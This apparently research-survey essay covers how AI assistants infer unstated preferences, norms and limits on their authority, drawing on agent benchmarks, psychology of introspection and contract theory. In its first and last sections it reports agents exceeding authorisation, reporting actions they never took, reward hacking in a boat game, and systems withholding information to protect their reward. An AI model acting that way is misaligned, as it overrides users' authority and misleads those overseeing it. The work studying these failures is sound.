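# Specifying and Renegotiating Implicit Norms and Preferences in Human-AI Interaction

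## What people expect of an AI system without saying it

People who give an AI system a task state only part of what they want. The rest are implicit expectations, which a person never stated but would fault the system for not meeting. Several fields, including decision theory, machine learning, law and the study of social norms, address how a system should find these expectations, act on them and revise them. The question matters most for AI agents, which send messages, edit files and book appointments on a person's behalf. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, point out that a user who hands over a task also hands over discretion about how to do it, since an instruction such as "fix a piece of code" leaves the method open.

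Researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums and used a language model to pick out 6,623 complaints about how an agent had carried out a task. In 13.0 percent of these, the agent had ignored an explicit instruction, and in 11.5 percent it had departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. Many of the others were about things few users would think to give instructions on: the agent had reported actions it never took (10.3 percent), done work outside the task (7.5 percent), or taken consequential steps without asking first (4.2 percent). The complaints show that users object to many things their instructions didn't cover, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often each failure happens, because people post about what annoys them.

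A manager connects an AI assistant to her email and calendar and tells it to "handle my scheduling and routine mail." She does not mention that she takes no meetings before nine, that messages to her boss need a different tone from messages to her team, or that no reply should go to a client in her name until she has seen it. The assistant could get all three wrong and still follow her instruction, and she would object to each mistake for a different reason.

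### Preferences, norms and limits on authority

The nine o'clock rule is a preference. A preference is one person's ranking of outcomes or ways of acting, and that person may revise it alone. If her mornings become easier in the spring, she can start taking calls at eight without anyone else's agreement.

The manager's tone with her superior, by contrast, follows a norm, a standard of conduct that a group upholds through approval and disapproval and that no member can revise alone. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) calls a behaviour normative when a widespread and customary pattern of sanctions encourages it or discourages its opposite. A sanction is any utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval, from gossip to a car horn. If the manager tells the assistant to write to her superior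 the way she writes to an old friend, the assistant can comply, but the superior will still find the message rude.

Leibo and colleagues use the word "norm" only for standards that bind even strangers. They exclude the habits of families and friends, which depend on the history of the people involved. If the manager and her superior have worked together for ten years and long ago dropped all greetings, they created that custom themselves and can end it. A firm's customs lie somewhere between the two, though a new employee encounters them much as a stranger encounters a norm.

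*Cultural Compass* (2026) notes that "norm" can refer to the average behaviour of a group as well as to the behaviour its members expect. An assistant that learns from old email will pick up norms in the first, looser sense. If most of the manager's colleagues answer clients within a day, that is an average, and it becomes a norm in the stricter sense only if a slower reply draws complaints. The paper also observes that research on language models and social norms has examined norms between humans but not what people expect of the AI itself. These expectations may differ, since a client who forgives a curt line from a busy manager may not forgive it from her software.

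The rule about client replies limits the assistant's authority, meaning what it may do at all, however good the result. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from agency law, where one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and subject to her control. In the paper's opening case, a woman asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a good list but also archives several threads and deletes some promotions. Although she loses nothing of value, the agent has done something she never allowed.

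An assistant can know what a user likes without knowing what it may do on her behalf. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, give the example of a user who dislikes cold sales pitches but has not authorised an assistant to turn them down. They tested this with pairs of conversation histories in which the assistant proposes a standing arrangement. The user accepts the proposal in one history and passes over it in the other, so the assistant should later act in the first case and ask in the second. Across four lightweight models and several memory systems, no combination handled both cases correctly in more than 23 percent of pairs.

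People do seem to hold such limits without announcing them. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students carry out five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and rate from 1 to 5 how much they wanted it to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for writing and sending an email to a professor. Averages for the other four tasks were between 2.40 and 2.85, with the lowest for the task with the highest stakes, checking which file to submit for a grade. All 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. One had told the agent to send the message and still thought it should have stopped for review. The sample is small and all from one university, and the email differed from the other tasks in several ways, such as being irreversible and reaching another person, so the study cannot show which difference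 mattered. The results are still evidence against the idea that people simply want more control when more is at stake.

To measure how often agents overstep, Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. Each task includes an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of actions that fall outside the assignment but are technically possible in the test environment. The agents took at least one of the listed actions in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. A higher setting for reasoning effort made almost no difference. On matched tasks, the rate did not differ significantly between oversteps that would cause direct harm (17.9 percent) and those that would not (20.8 percent), so training an agent to avoid harm probably does not teach it to stay within its assignment. Because every task is based on a known failure, Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a user who delegates five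 tasks can expect one to go beyond what she authorised is too strong.

Technical permissions do not set the boundary either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a typical permission, such as one to read files, does not specify the purpose of the task or the permitted recipients. An assistant with the access to write to the manager's superior can also write to the manager's clients.

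A single message can involve preferences, norms and authority. Suppose a client writes on Monday to ask a manager for a meeting on Thursday at eight. Whether the manager minds the hour is a matter of preference. Norms govern how promptly and politely to reply to a client, and authority determines whether the assistant may send the reply. The assistant could be right about the manager's preferences and the office's norms and still lack permission to send anything.

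### Open requests and unspoken knowledge

A request is underspecified when several outcomes would satisfy its wording but the person would accept only some of them. Dozens of slots might satisfy "Find half an hour with the client next week", but the manager might be happy with only six. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) collect such requests in *Implicit Intelligence*. One is "Delete old documents to free up space", which surely means that files without a backup should stay, though it doesn't say so. Another is "Forward the project email thread to the new vendor", which requires removing internal remarks about pricing.

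They turned such requests into 205 scenarios on a simulated phone, where an agent could discover the unstated requirement by looking around. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the scenarios. This figure doesn't measure what current models can do, because the researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, the agents could not ask questions, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The failures are more informative than the score, because they show that models often acted on the information they already had without checking the calendar or current settings for what was missing.

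*MobileGrail* (2026), which deals with agents that operate phones, lets an agent use the context it finds to fill in a missing detail of an authorised action, but not to add a new action. The agent may take an event's address from a booking confirmation, but it may not follow an instruction in the same confirmation to forward the user's itinerary to an outside address. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark for email, calendar and support-ticket agents, is stricter. The only unrequested change it allows is marking a message as read, and only when the agent has also replied to, forwarded, archived, deleted or moved that message. The task must explicitly authorise every calendar change. This rule is easy to check, which a benchmark needs, but it conflicts with "handle my scheduling", by which the manager plainly meant that some changes should go ahead. She also left the extent of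 the agent's authority unspecified.

She could easily have stated some of what she left out. Leibo and colleagues call a norm explicit when people can state it as a rule, as with laws and proverbs. "Copy the account lead on every message to a client" would be an explicit norm in her office. A norm is implicit when people recognise and agree on instances of it but cannot state it as one rule. The standard example is how close to stand to someone in conversation. Another is how warm to be in an email to a superior.

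Tacit knowledge, a term that goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is what a person can do or judge without being able to say how. For example, a manager sees that a draft is too informal, changes two words and sends it, but can't state the rule she followed when asked. She used her own skill to apply a norm that belongs to her office.

People are also better at recognising a breach of their expectations than at listing what would count as one. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to describe an occasion when an agent had failed their expectations, and only 36 gave a specific example that qualified. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, but 13 of the 16 participants who later read a scenario about it said it had happened to them.

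### Asking and inferring

Decision analysis, which developed in the 1960s to help executives and officials make hard choices, uses preference elicitation, which means asking people questions or showing them options until their answers reveal how they rank the outcomes. A classic question compares a certain outcome with a gamble. Suppose a manager has told her assistant "no meetings before nine", and a client can meet her tomorrow at eight. A slot at ten may open up, but if she waits for it and it doesn't, the meeting slips to next month. The analyst gives ten o'clock a value of 1 and next month a value of 0, and asks how probable the later slot would have to be before she would wait. If she answers 0.7, the eight o'clock meeting is worth 0.7 to her, and the assistant should take it whenever the chance of a slot at ten is lower than that, so her rule is not absolute. The method assumes that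 she has a ranking, that she can report it, and that her answers are consistent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern which guarantees that, under those conditions, numbers of this kind can represent her ranking.

In AI research, value learning means having a system infer what people want from evidence instead of programming it in. It borrows from economics the idea of revealed preference, that a person's choices show what she prefers. The usual model allows for mistakes by assuming that she is more likely to choose an option the better it is for her, but never certain to. If the manager declined eleven of twelve invitations to meetings before nine last year, the assistant can infer that she dislikes early meetings without asking her. This assumes that her choices reflect what she wants, which they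 may not. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes doing what a person's behaviour reveals she prefers from doing what she instructs, what she intends, and what she would want if she were rational and informed. A manager who answers client calls every Sunday evening reveals a preference for taking them, but she might reject that preference after a moment's thought.

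Both traditions assume that the preference exists before anyone looks for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that methods which learn a reward from human choices treat preferences as static, complete, acontextual and asocial. Completeness alone is a strong assumption, because it means the manager already ranks every pair of options, including pairs she has never thought about. If, for example, she has never considered whether the assistant should accept a client's lunch invitation for her, her calendar contains no evidence of a preference, and asking her would lead her to construct one.

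Limits on authority fit neither method well. With a perfect ranking of outcomes, the assistant would know which reply the manager would like best, but not whether it may send that reply. The manager lifts that limit by giving permission, and even an accurate prediction that she would give it does not lift the limit. A defender of the two traditions could answer that the limit is one more preference, for an assistant that asks first. That explains why she would object if the assistant didn't ask, but not why her permission lifts the limit.

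### The working parts

A system that copes with unstated expectations has to do several things, which the manager's assistant would meet in roughly this order.

1. Fill gaps. On the first day it knows nothing about her in particular, so it falls back on norms that most offices share, much as a court does with an incomplete contract, and writes formally to her superior.
2. Infer. From a year of declined invitations it concludes that she avoids early meetings.
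3. Ask. Where a wrong guess would be costly, as with a reply to a client, it puts a question to her.
4. Help her form a view. When she has no answer about the lunch invitation, it lays out what accepting would involve.
5. Store what it has learned, together with where each item applies and whether she agreed to it or the assistant merely proposed it.
6. Detect change. In April she accepts an eight o'clock call, then two more, which could be preference drift or just a busy month.
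7. Renegotiate, which means reopening a settled expectation so that person and system both know what now applies. The assistant asks whether the nine o'clock rule still stands, and she says that it does, except for clients in Asia.

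## Why people cannot say what they expect

The manager who told her assistant to "handle my scheduling and routine mail" left out a lot. A designer could ask her for a fuller list, but how much that would help depends on why she left each thing out. She may never have noticed that she expected it, or she may have thought it too obvious to mention. She may be able to judge an email without knowing what her judgement depends on, or she may not have a view yet. Sociologists and psychologists have studied these four causes separately, and the quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

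### Expectations that go unnoticed

People who take something for granted do not think of it as an assumption, so a researcher cannot simply ask them about it. In *Studies in the routine grounds of everyday activities*, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel (1964) instead had his students break everyday assumptions and report what happened. Sociologists call these exercises breaching experiments.

In the best known of these experiments, students acted like lodgers in their own homes. Scambler recounts in *Sociological Theorists* that they kept this up for between 15 minutes and an hour, and were especially polite, cautious, impersonal and formal. Their families could make no sense of it. Things returned to normal when the students explained themselves, but according to Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*, most families found the exercise neither funny nor instructive.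 One student's sister replied, "Please, no more of these experiments. We're not rats, you know."

These students were behaving better than usual by any written rule of manners. If someone had asked their families beforehand what they expected of a son or daughter at home, they would hardly have thought to mention not being too polite. An AI assistant can offend in the same way. If it opens a note to the manager's closest colleague with "I hope this message finds you well", the colleague may wonder what he has done wrong. The manager never had a rule against the phrase and would not have thought of one.

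In another of Garfinkel's exercises, students insisted that people clarify ordinary remarks in conversation. When a woman said she had had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant, and she answered with hostility. People expect others to fill in what is obvious, so an assistant that asks about everything violates that expectation.

A complete list of rules would not solve the problem either. The Society Pages' *How to exit an elevator* quotes the sociologist John Heritage, who explains that Garfinkel thought rules mattered but held that people work out between them how a rule applies. For example, the rule "be brief with suppliers" does not settle whether to be brief with a supplier whose warehouse has just burned down.

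The breaching experiments were demonstrations with no control group, and the students who wrote the reports knew what they were supposed to find. The experiments therefore can't show how many such expectations people hold or how strongly they hold them. Their results fit the later finding of Mittal and colleagues that users of AI agents failed to list a fault that most of them recognised once they read about it.

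### Things that seem too obvious to say

The manager could state some of her expectations at once, but she judges that she doesn't need to. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation works because each person assumes the other is giving as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. A good speaker therefore leaves out the obvious. If the manager told a new employee to "reply to the client, and don't insult him", the employee would wonder what had happened between her and the client.

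How much information a listener needs depends on common ground. The psychologist Herbert Clark used this term for what people know and know that they share, for example because they work in the same profession or sat through the same meeting. A language model's training text covers much of what people in an office take for granted. But a user would have to tell the assistant about last Tuesday's quarrel with a client, unless there is some record of it in the files the assistant can read.

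People also overestimate how much the other side knows. Elizabeth Newton tested this in her 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford. One participant chose a song from a list of 25 well-known ones and tapped its rhythm on a table, and another tried to name it. Listeners identified three of 120 songs, or 2.5 percent (The Pastor's Workshop, *Tappers and Listeners*). The tappers had predicted 50 percent (dsebastien, *Tappers and Listeners*). The usual explanation is that tappers hear the melody in their heads as they tap and can't imagine hearing only the knocks.

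These figures deserve some caution because they come from one unpublished dissertation and most people know them from retellings. Tapping also removes nearly everything that identifies a tune, so the gap is probably much wider than it would be for an instruction in plain English. But the same mechanism applies to written instructions. When the manager writes "tell the client we're fine with the change", she has in mind which client, which change, and her one reservation about the date. If the assistant asks "which change?", she can answer in a few words, but she is unlikely to volunteer the answer because her sentence already seems complete to her.

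### Judgements people cannot explain

Tacit knowledge is harder to draw out, even from someone who wants to state it. Polanyi's example was picking out a familiar face among thousands. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the stronger claim that people explain their judgements readily and in good faith, but are often wrong.

In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer suggested it, virtually all of them denied it. (Nisbett and Wilson had been trying to find out whether smell affected the choice, and came across the effect of position by accident.)

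In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then took what looked like an unrelated test. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when the test asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students who gave the target answer rose from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all of them could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

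People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86 percent of those who had read it thought it had added to the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted almost exactly the effect that the others reported. Both groups therefore seem to have relied on the same common-sense theory about what moves a reader, and having read the full scene did not help students judge the description's effect.

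Suppose the manager rejects a draft email to her boss and, when the assistant asks why, says it is too long. Length is a plausible fault in an email, so she would probably give that reason even if something else had bothered her. If she actually disliked the use of her boss's first name in the greeting, the assistant will write shorter drafts from then on but keep using the first name.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Critics soon objected that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that the stocking study tested whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. This distinction may save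 introspection as a philosophical notion, but it helps little in building an assistant, because the assistant needs the cause, namely which feature of the draft made the manager reject it.

The reply by K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon is more useful in practice. They argued that people's reports are reliable when they say aloud what they are thinking as they work, and much less so when they explain themselves afterwards. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute between the two pairs of researchers as typical of how polarised views of introspection had become, but the two pairs largely agree about the manager's case. An assistant would do better to have her talk while she edits a draft than to ask for her reasons the next day. But if she has written such emails for twenty years, she no longer attends to the steps, and thinking aloud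 will reveal only the changes she makes.

Nisbett and Wilson compared groups, so they could not tell which shoppers the position had swayed. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect mistaken explanations in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times, he used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected.

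Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 percent. Including those who claimed afterwards to have noticed raised the figure to at most 26 percent. Otherwise, participants explained a choice they had not made, and independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones. Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had. A few fitted only the face the participant had originally chosen, so the real choice had left some trace. The team named the effect choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present it as a way to take up Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they describe as much cited but lacking a research programme to continue it.

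Choice blindness has replicated. The same team found a detection rate of 27.5 percent with 80 new participants, and a French group using the same photographs got 33 percent under similar conditions. Vogel, in a doctoral thesis at Lund University, found that people miss false feedback even after the experimenter tells them to look for it. But the participants in these experiments choose between two strangers' faces, usually within seconds, and the choice matters little. A manager who rejected a draft to an important client would very likely notice if it went out anyway.

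The French group also offered the most hopeful reply, *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013), which repeated the experiment with 30 students. For one of the three switched photographs, each participant had a guided interview before seeing the picture again. The interviewer brought the participant back to the moment of choosing and asked what they had looked at first and what happened after that, but never why they had made the choice. Whenever the participant drifted into general explanations, he led them back to that moment. Participants detected the switch in 20 of 25 cases after these interviews, against 16 of 48 without one.

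The interviewer knew which photographs had been switched because he had switched them himself. Petitmengin and colleagues defend this by saying that he never suggested anything about the faces, which they could check in the recordings. A more serious objection is that someone who has spent half an hour recalling a face will notice when she is shown a different one, but that shows she remembers what she chose, and she might still be wrong about why. The method is also too slow for everyday use, since the interviews lasted between 17 and 45 minutes for choices that took about three seconds.

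*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people can report what drives their choices. It describes five studies with 1,144 participants. In the main studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. On average, these stated weights correlated with the weights that best accounted for their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports that earlier studies comparing weights obtained by different methods typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70.

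Part of this accuracy came easily, because about half the participants in the studies of homes had used a single attribute and only needed to name it. Excluding them, however, lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. More tellingly, Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for accuracy, but these observers still judged the weights less accurately than the participant had. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, a well-motivated observer with a good common-sense theory should have done as well as the participant.

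The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would report influences accurately when those influences are conspicuous and plausible, and Morris and colleagues gave people nine labelled attributes. Scheduling often involves similarly clear attributes, so the manager can probably say with fair accuracy that a client's importance matters more to her than the hour of the meeting. She has no list of attributes for the warmth of an email, so her explanations of that preference are much less reliable.

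Asking people for reasons can also change their judgement. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate strawberry jams. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with expert tasters than those who only rated them. A study of 243 students choosing college courses gave a similar result. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, introspection likely drew attention to features that stood out but had little to do with quality.

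Expert opinion is an odd standard for whether a student likes a jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that thinking about reasons might lead to better-informed attitudes, and they used a fairer test by checking whether people stayed happy with their choice. Participants who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it three weeks later. An assistant that demands a justification for every edit could similarly push the manager towards standards that are easy to put into words, such as length, and away from the ones she cares about.

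### Preferences that do not exist yet

The manager has no view yet on lunch invitations, so no method of questioning can uncover one. In a 1991 article, "Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions on this problem. At one extreme, people have an answer ready for any question about what they value, and the questioner only has to phrase the question well. At the other, they hold firm values on a few basic and familiar matters and must work out the rest when asked. A preference worked out this way is called a constructed preference.

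Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic provided the classic evidence in 1971, using pairs of bets. Suppose one bet gives a 90 percent chance of winning $10 and another gives a 30 percent chance of winning $30, so each is worth $9 on average. Many people choose the bet with the better odds. But when the experimenter asks for the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they ask more for the $30 bet.

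No single ranking can produce both answers. Someone who would sell the likely bet for $8 and the long shot for $11 values each bet the same as its price. She prefers $11 to $8, so she should also prefer the long shot, yet she chose the likely bet. A common explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when they name a price and on the chance of winning when they choose.

The decision analyst's question about early meetings could have the same problem. The manager said she would wait for a ten o'clock slot only if the chance of getting it were at least 70 percent. If the assistant offered her a choice between a certain meeting at eight and an 80 percent chance of one at ten, she might well take the meeting at eight. The assistant would then have two conflicting answers and no basis for calling either her real preference.

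Preference reversals have replicated many times, including in experiments by sceptics. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate them by using real money and ruling out other explanations, but the reversals persisted. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems influence what people want, cites the related and equally familiar finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the probabilities are the same. It concludes that asking people about their preferences helps to form them.

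According to James Bettman and colleagues, people don't have the time or memory to keep a ready-made preference about everything, so they put one together with whatever shortcut suits the situation. The choices that Morris and colleagues recorded are consistent with this, since only about 40 percent of their participants weighed all the attributes as classical theory assumes.

Plott later offered economists another explanation of such results. He argued that people have stable preferences but need to discover them, so their answers are erratic when a task is new and become stable with practice, real consequences and feedback. Reversals became rarer in experiments where people traded the same bets repeatedly, which supports his view. The manager meets these conditions with meetings. She has scheduled hundreds and lived with the results, so her dislike of early ones is probably stable. But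 she has had no practice with software accepting lunch invitations for her.

A preference can become stable, however, without having existed all along. *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020) covers an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which students first considered whether they would buy a product at a price made from the last digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, but students also consistently offered more for the better of two similar products. The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness because the choices were orderly even though they started from a meaningless number. Later replications found a much weaker effect of the digits, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

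Both sides accept that people's first answers to an unfamiliar question are unreliable, but they disagree about whether the way people gain practice affects the preference they end up with. If Plott is right, the manager will reach the same view of lunch invitations whichever ones the assistant shows her first, but if she is constructing her preference, the early examples may determine it. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that choosing an option can itself make people like it more, mostly when their initial preference was weak. For lunch invitations, it is therefore safer to design the assistant as if the manager is constructing her preference, because varying the examples does little harm if Plott is right.

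### A different remedy for each cause

Some expectations go unnoticed until something violates them. Suppose an assistant drafts a manager's reply to a client who has asked for a later deadline, and it copies in the manager's boss because earlier messages in the thread did. The manager objects as soon as she sees the draft, but she would never have thought to forbid this beforehand, even if the assistant had asked, "Is there anything I should avoid?" Showing her a draft reveals the expectation before the violation does any damage.

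The draft also has to give a new date. She knows which date she can accept but forgot that the assistant doesn't, so it should ask her.

A user changes "We regret any inconvenience" to "Sorry for the muddle" in an email to a client and sends it. From thirty such edits, her assistant can learn something about how she writes to that client that she couldn't have told it. Judgements like this create the articulability gap, the part of people's shared judgement that a trained model can predict but written criteria cannot. If she says she wants formal emails but keeps making them friendlier, her edits are the better guide to her taste, although what she says still determines what the assistant may do.

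Finally, the client proposes to discuss the new deadline over lunch, and the manager does not know whether she wants her assistant to accept such invitations. If the assistant asked her for a rule, she would give one, but her answer might change with the wording of the question, and her calendar contains no similar decisions to learn from. She needs some experience first, so the assistant could show her how accepting or declining would affect her week, let her decide on several invitations herself, and wait to set a standing rule until her decisions become consistent.

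The assistant will not always know which of the four causes it is facing, because an instruction that omits something looks the same in each case. The user's response to a question about the omission gives some indication. If she answers at once and her later edits agree, she knew what she wanted but hadn't said it. If she answers at once but her edits contradict the answer, that suggests tacit knowledge. If her answer changes when the assistant rephrases the question, she is probably still making up her mind, and the assistant should not yet store her answer as a preference.

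## How shared norms fill the gaps in an instruction

Until the manager's assistant has learned her habits, it must rely on general office norms, as a new employee does. Courts fill gaps in a similar way when two parties dispute something their contract doesn't cover, so lawyers and economists have spent decades studying how an agreement can work when most of its terms are unstated.

### Instructions as incomplete contracts

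A complete contract would fix what each party must do, and what they get for it, in every possible state of the world, but nobody writes such contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to arrive next Tuesday, for $200. The order doesn't cover a hurricane that wipes out the crop or a delivery of rotten peas, even though it looks complete.

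Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the designer of an AI system is in the same position as someone writing a contract. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward function, which assigns a value to every action in every situation, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. They think such gaps between the reward and the designer's intent are routine and largely unavoidable. To show why, they match the reasons economists give for incomplete contracts with counterparts in AI design.

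| Why a contract leaves something out | Counterpart in designing an AI system |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every circumstance. | The designer does not foresee every side effect. |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much. | Engineers decide not to code for further cases. |
| Nobody can describe the circumstance clearly, or prove it to a court at reasonable cost. | No known technique can train a system on that reward. |
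| The parties expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. | The designer plans to revise the reward after seeing how the system behaves. |
| The parties leave the point to a judge, who will know more if a dispute arises. | The designer leaves the point to a third party. |
| One side gains by keeping quiet about a gap. | The designer withholds information from a system so that it learns better, or an advanced system withholds information to protect its current reward. |

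The manager's instruction has gaps for several of these reasons. She did not foresee that a client might write on a public holiday. Explaining the firm's sign-offs wasn't worth ten minutes of her time, and she can't describe the right tone for her superior in words that anyone could check. She could close some of these gaps with more effort. But it makes sense to leave others open if she will know in a month what the assistant does well, because detailed rules written today would rest on guesses.

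Adding terms to an instruction can also make the results worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied agents whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. A bonus for test scores draws a teacher's effort towards test preparation and away from creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars, where a strong reward for speed may make the car less courteous to other drivers, since courtesy is hard to reward. Similarly, if the manager demands an empty inbox by five every day, messages that need thought will probably get quick replies.

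Unlike an employee, who has interests of her own, an AI system in principle gets its goals from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that the system's goals still conflict with the designer's whenever the written reward differs from what the designer wants, because the system pursues the written reward.

Their paper is about reward functions, though, while the manager only typed a sentence. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to language models. Developers commonly ask people which of two responses is better and fit a reward function to their choices. Those choices can cover only a small share of the situations the model will meet. A model rewarded for helpfulness may learn to write long answers because they score well, even when they don't help.

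Stańczak and colleagues describe a user's prompt as the offer of a contract, which the model implicitly accepts or rejects. This stretches the contract analogy, since the developer fixed the reward during training and the prompt doesn't change it. It seems more accurate to treat the user's prompt and the developer's reward as two incomplete contracts. The prompt leaves most things to whatever the model learned in training, and the reward had gaps of its own.

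### Implied terms

In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase is later placed in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on the boxes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a person would walk around the vase, even if her contract paid her for each box and didn't mention vases.

The worker avoids breaking the vase because her contract includes more than its written terms. Courts and employers would read it as also forbidding her to break the vase, which lawyers call an implied term. If she ignored that term, she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Implied terms protect her too, since nobody would expect her to finish the work if her employer locked her out of the building. Both sides can accept a short contract because they can predict how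 an outsider would fill its gaps.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider it as impossible to write a community's norms into a system as to write a complete contract. They vary the example to show why giving the robot a rule against breaking things would not be enough. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase. But if the vase is a sacred object, the same patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. The mover can handle these cases because she can predict how the people around her would judge her actions. Their main claim is that AI systems will need this ability too. A designer could then penalize any action that the system expects the community to judge wrongful, much as guilt and shame penalize such actions in people.

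Learning norms in this sense differs from learning preferences. The manager's dislike of early meetings is a fact about her, and her calendar is good evidence of it. Whether a client's message can wait until Thursday depends on how clients and colleagues generally react to a late reply, so the assistant would learn more from the records of many offices than from her calendar.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer their claim as a conjecture and report no experiment. They cite research finding that very young children spontaneously criticise people who break the arbitrary rules of a game the children have just learned. This suggests people can pick up unfamiliar norms quickly, but it doesn't show how to build a machine that can.

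Filling gaps is usually harder than in the vase example, where nearly everyone agrees on the norm. An assistant has to fill a gap alone and before any dispute arises, whereas a court does so afterward and hears both sides. Norms also differ between communities. Stańczak and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends a bar for the evening in a region that prohibits alcohol, and they cite findings that existing models mostly reflect Western values. Norms change over time too, so a model that learned mainly from pre-pandemic text might still treat remote work as unprofessional.

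The law partly addresses such errors by treating most implied terms as defaults, which the parties can replace by agreeing on something else. The assistant should treat its guesses about office norms the same way. If the manager says that her superior hates formal emails, the assistant should stop writing them, whatever most offices do.

### How people follow norms they cannot state

If a system is to predict how a community will react, it helps to know how people do so. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that a person acts by completing a pattern, much as a language model completes a text. She works out what kind of situation she is in and what kind of person she is, then does what such a person would do there.

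In one example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. If there were a plate on the table instead of the banana, Alice wouldn't need to remember anyone telling her that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is already part of the network that completes the pattern. Much of what an instruction leaves out is knowledge of this kind.

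The theory defines a norm in terms of conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. Suppose an employee remembers colleagues replying to everyone on a thread. If she is following a convention, replacing more of those memories with memories of colleagues replying only to the sender would make her more likely to do the same.

Formally, a sanction is socially caused information that reverses which of two actions is more probable. Suppose an employee is more likely to reply to everyone on an email than only to the sender. A colleague then sighs about his full inbox, and this makes her more likely to reply only to the sender than to everyone. The sigh is a sanction, but a norm requires a customary pattern of such reactions.

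Sanctions also influence people who only hear about them. If someone remarks to a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister never finds out, but the friend now has a different idea of how prime ministers should behave. An assistant could learn in the same way from a complaint about another firm's manners in an old email thread.

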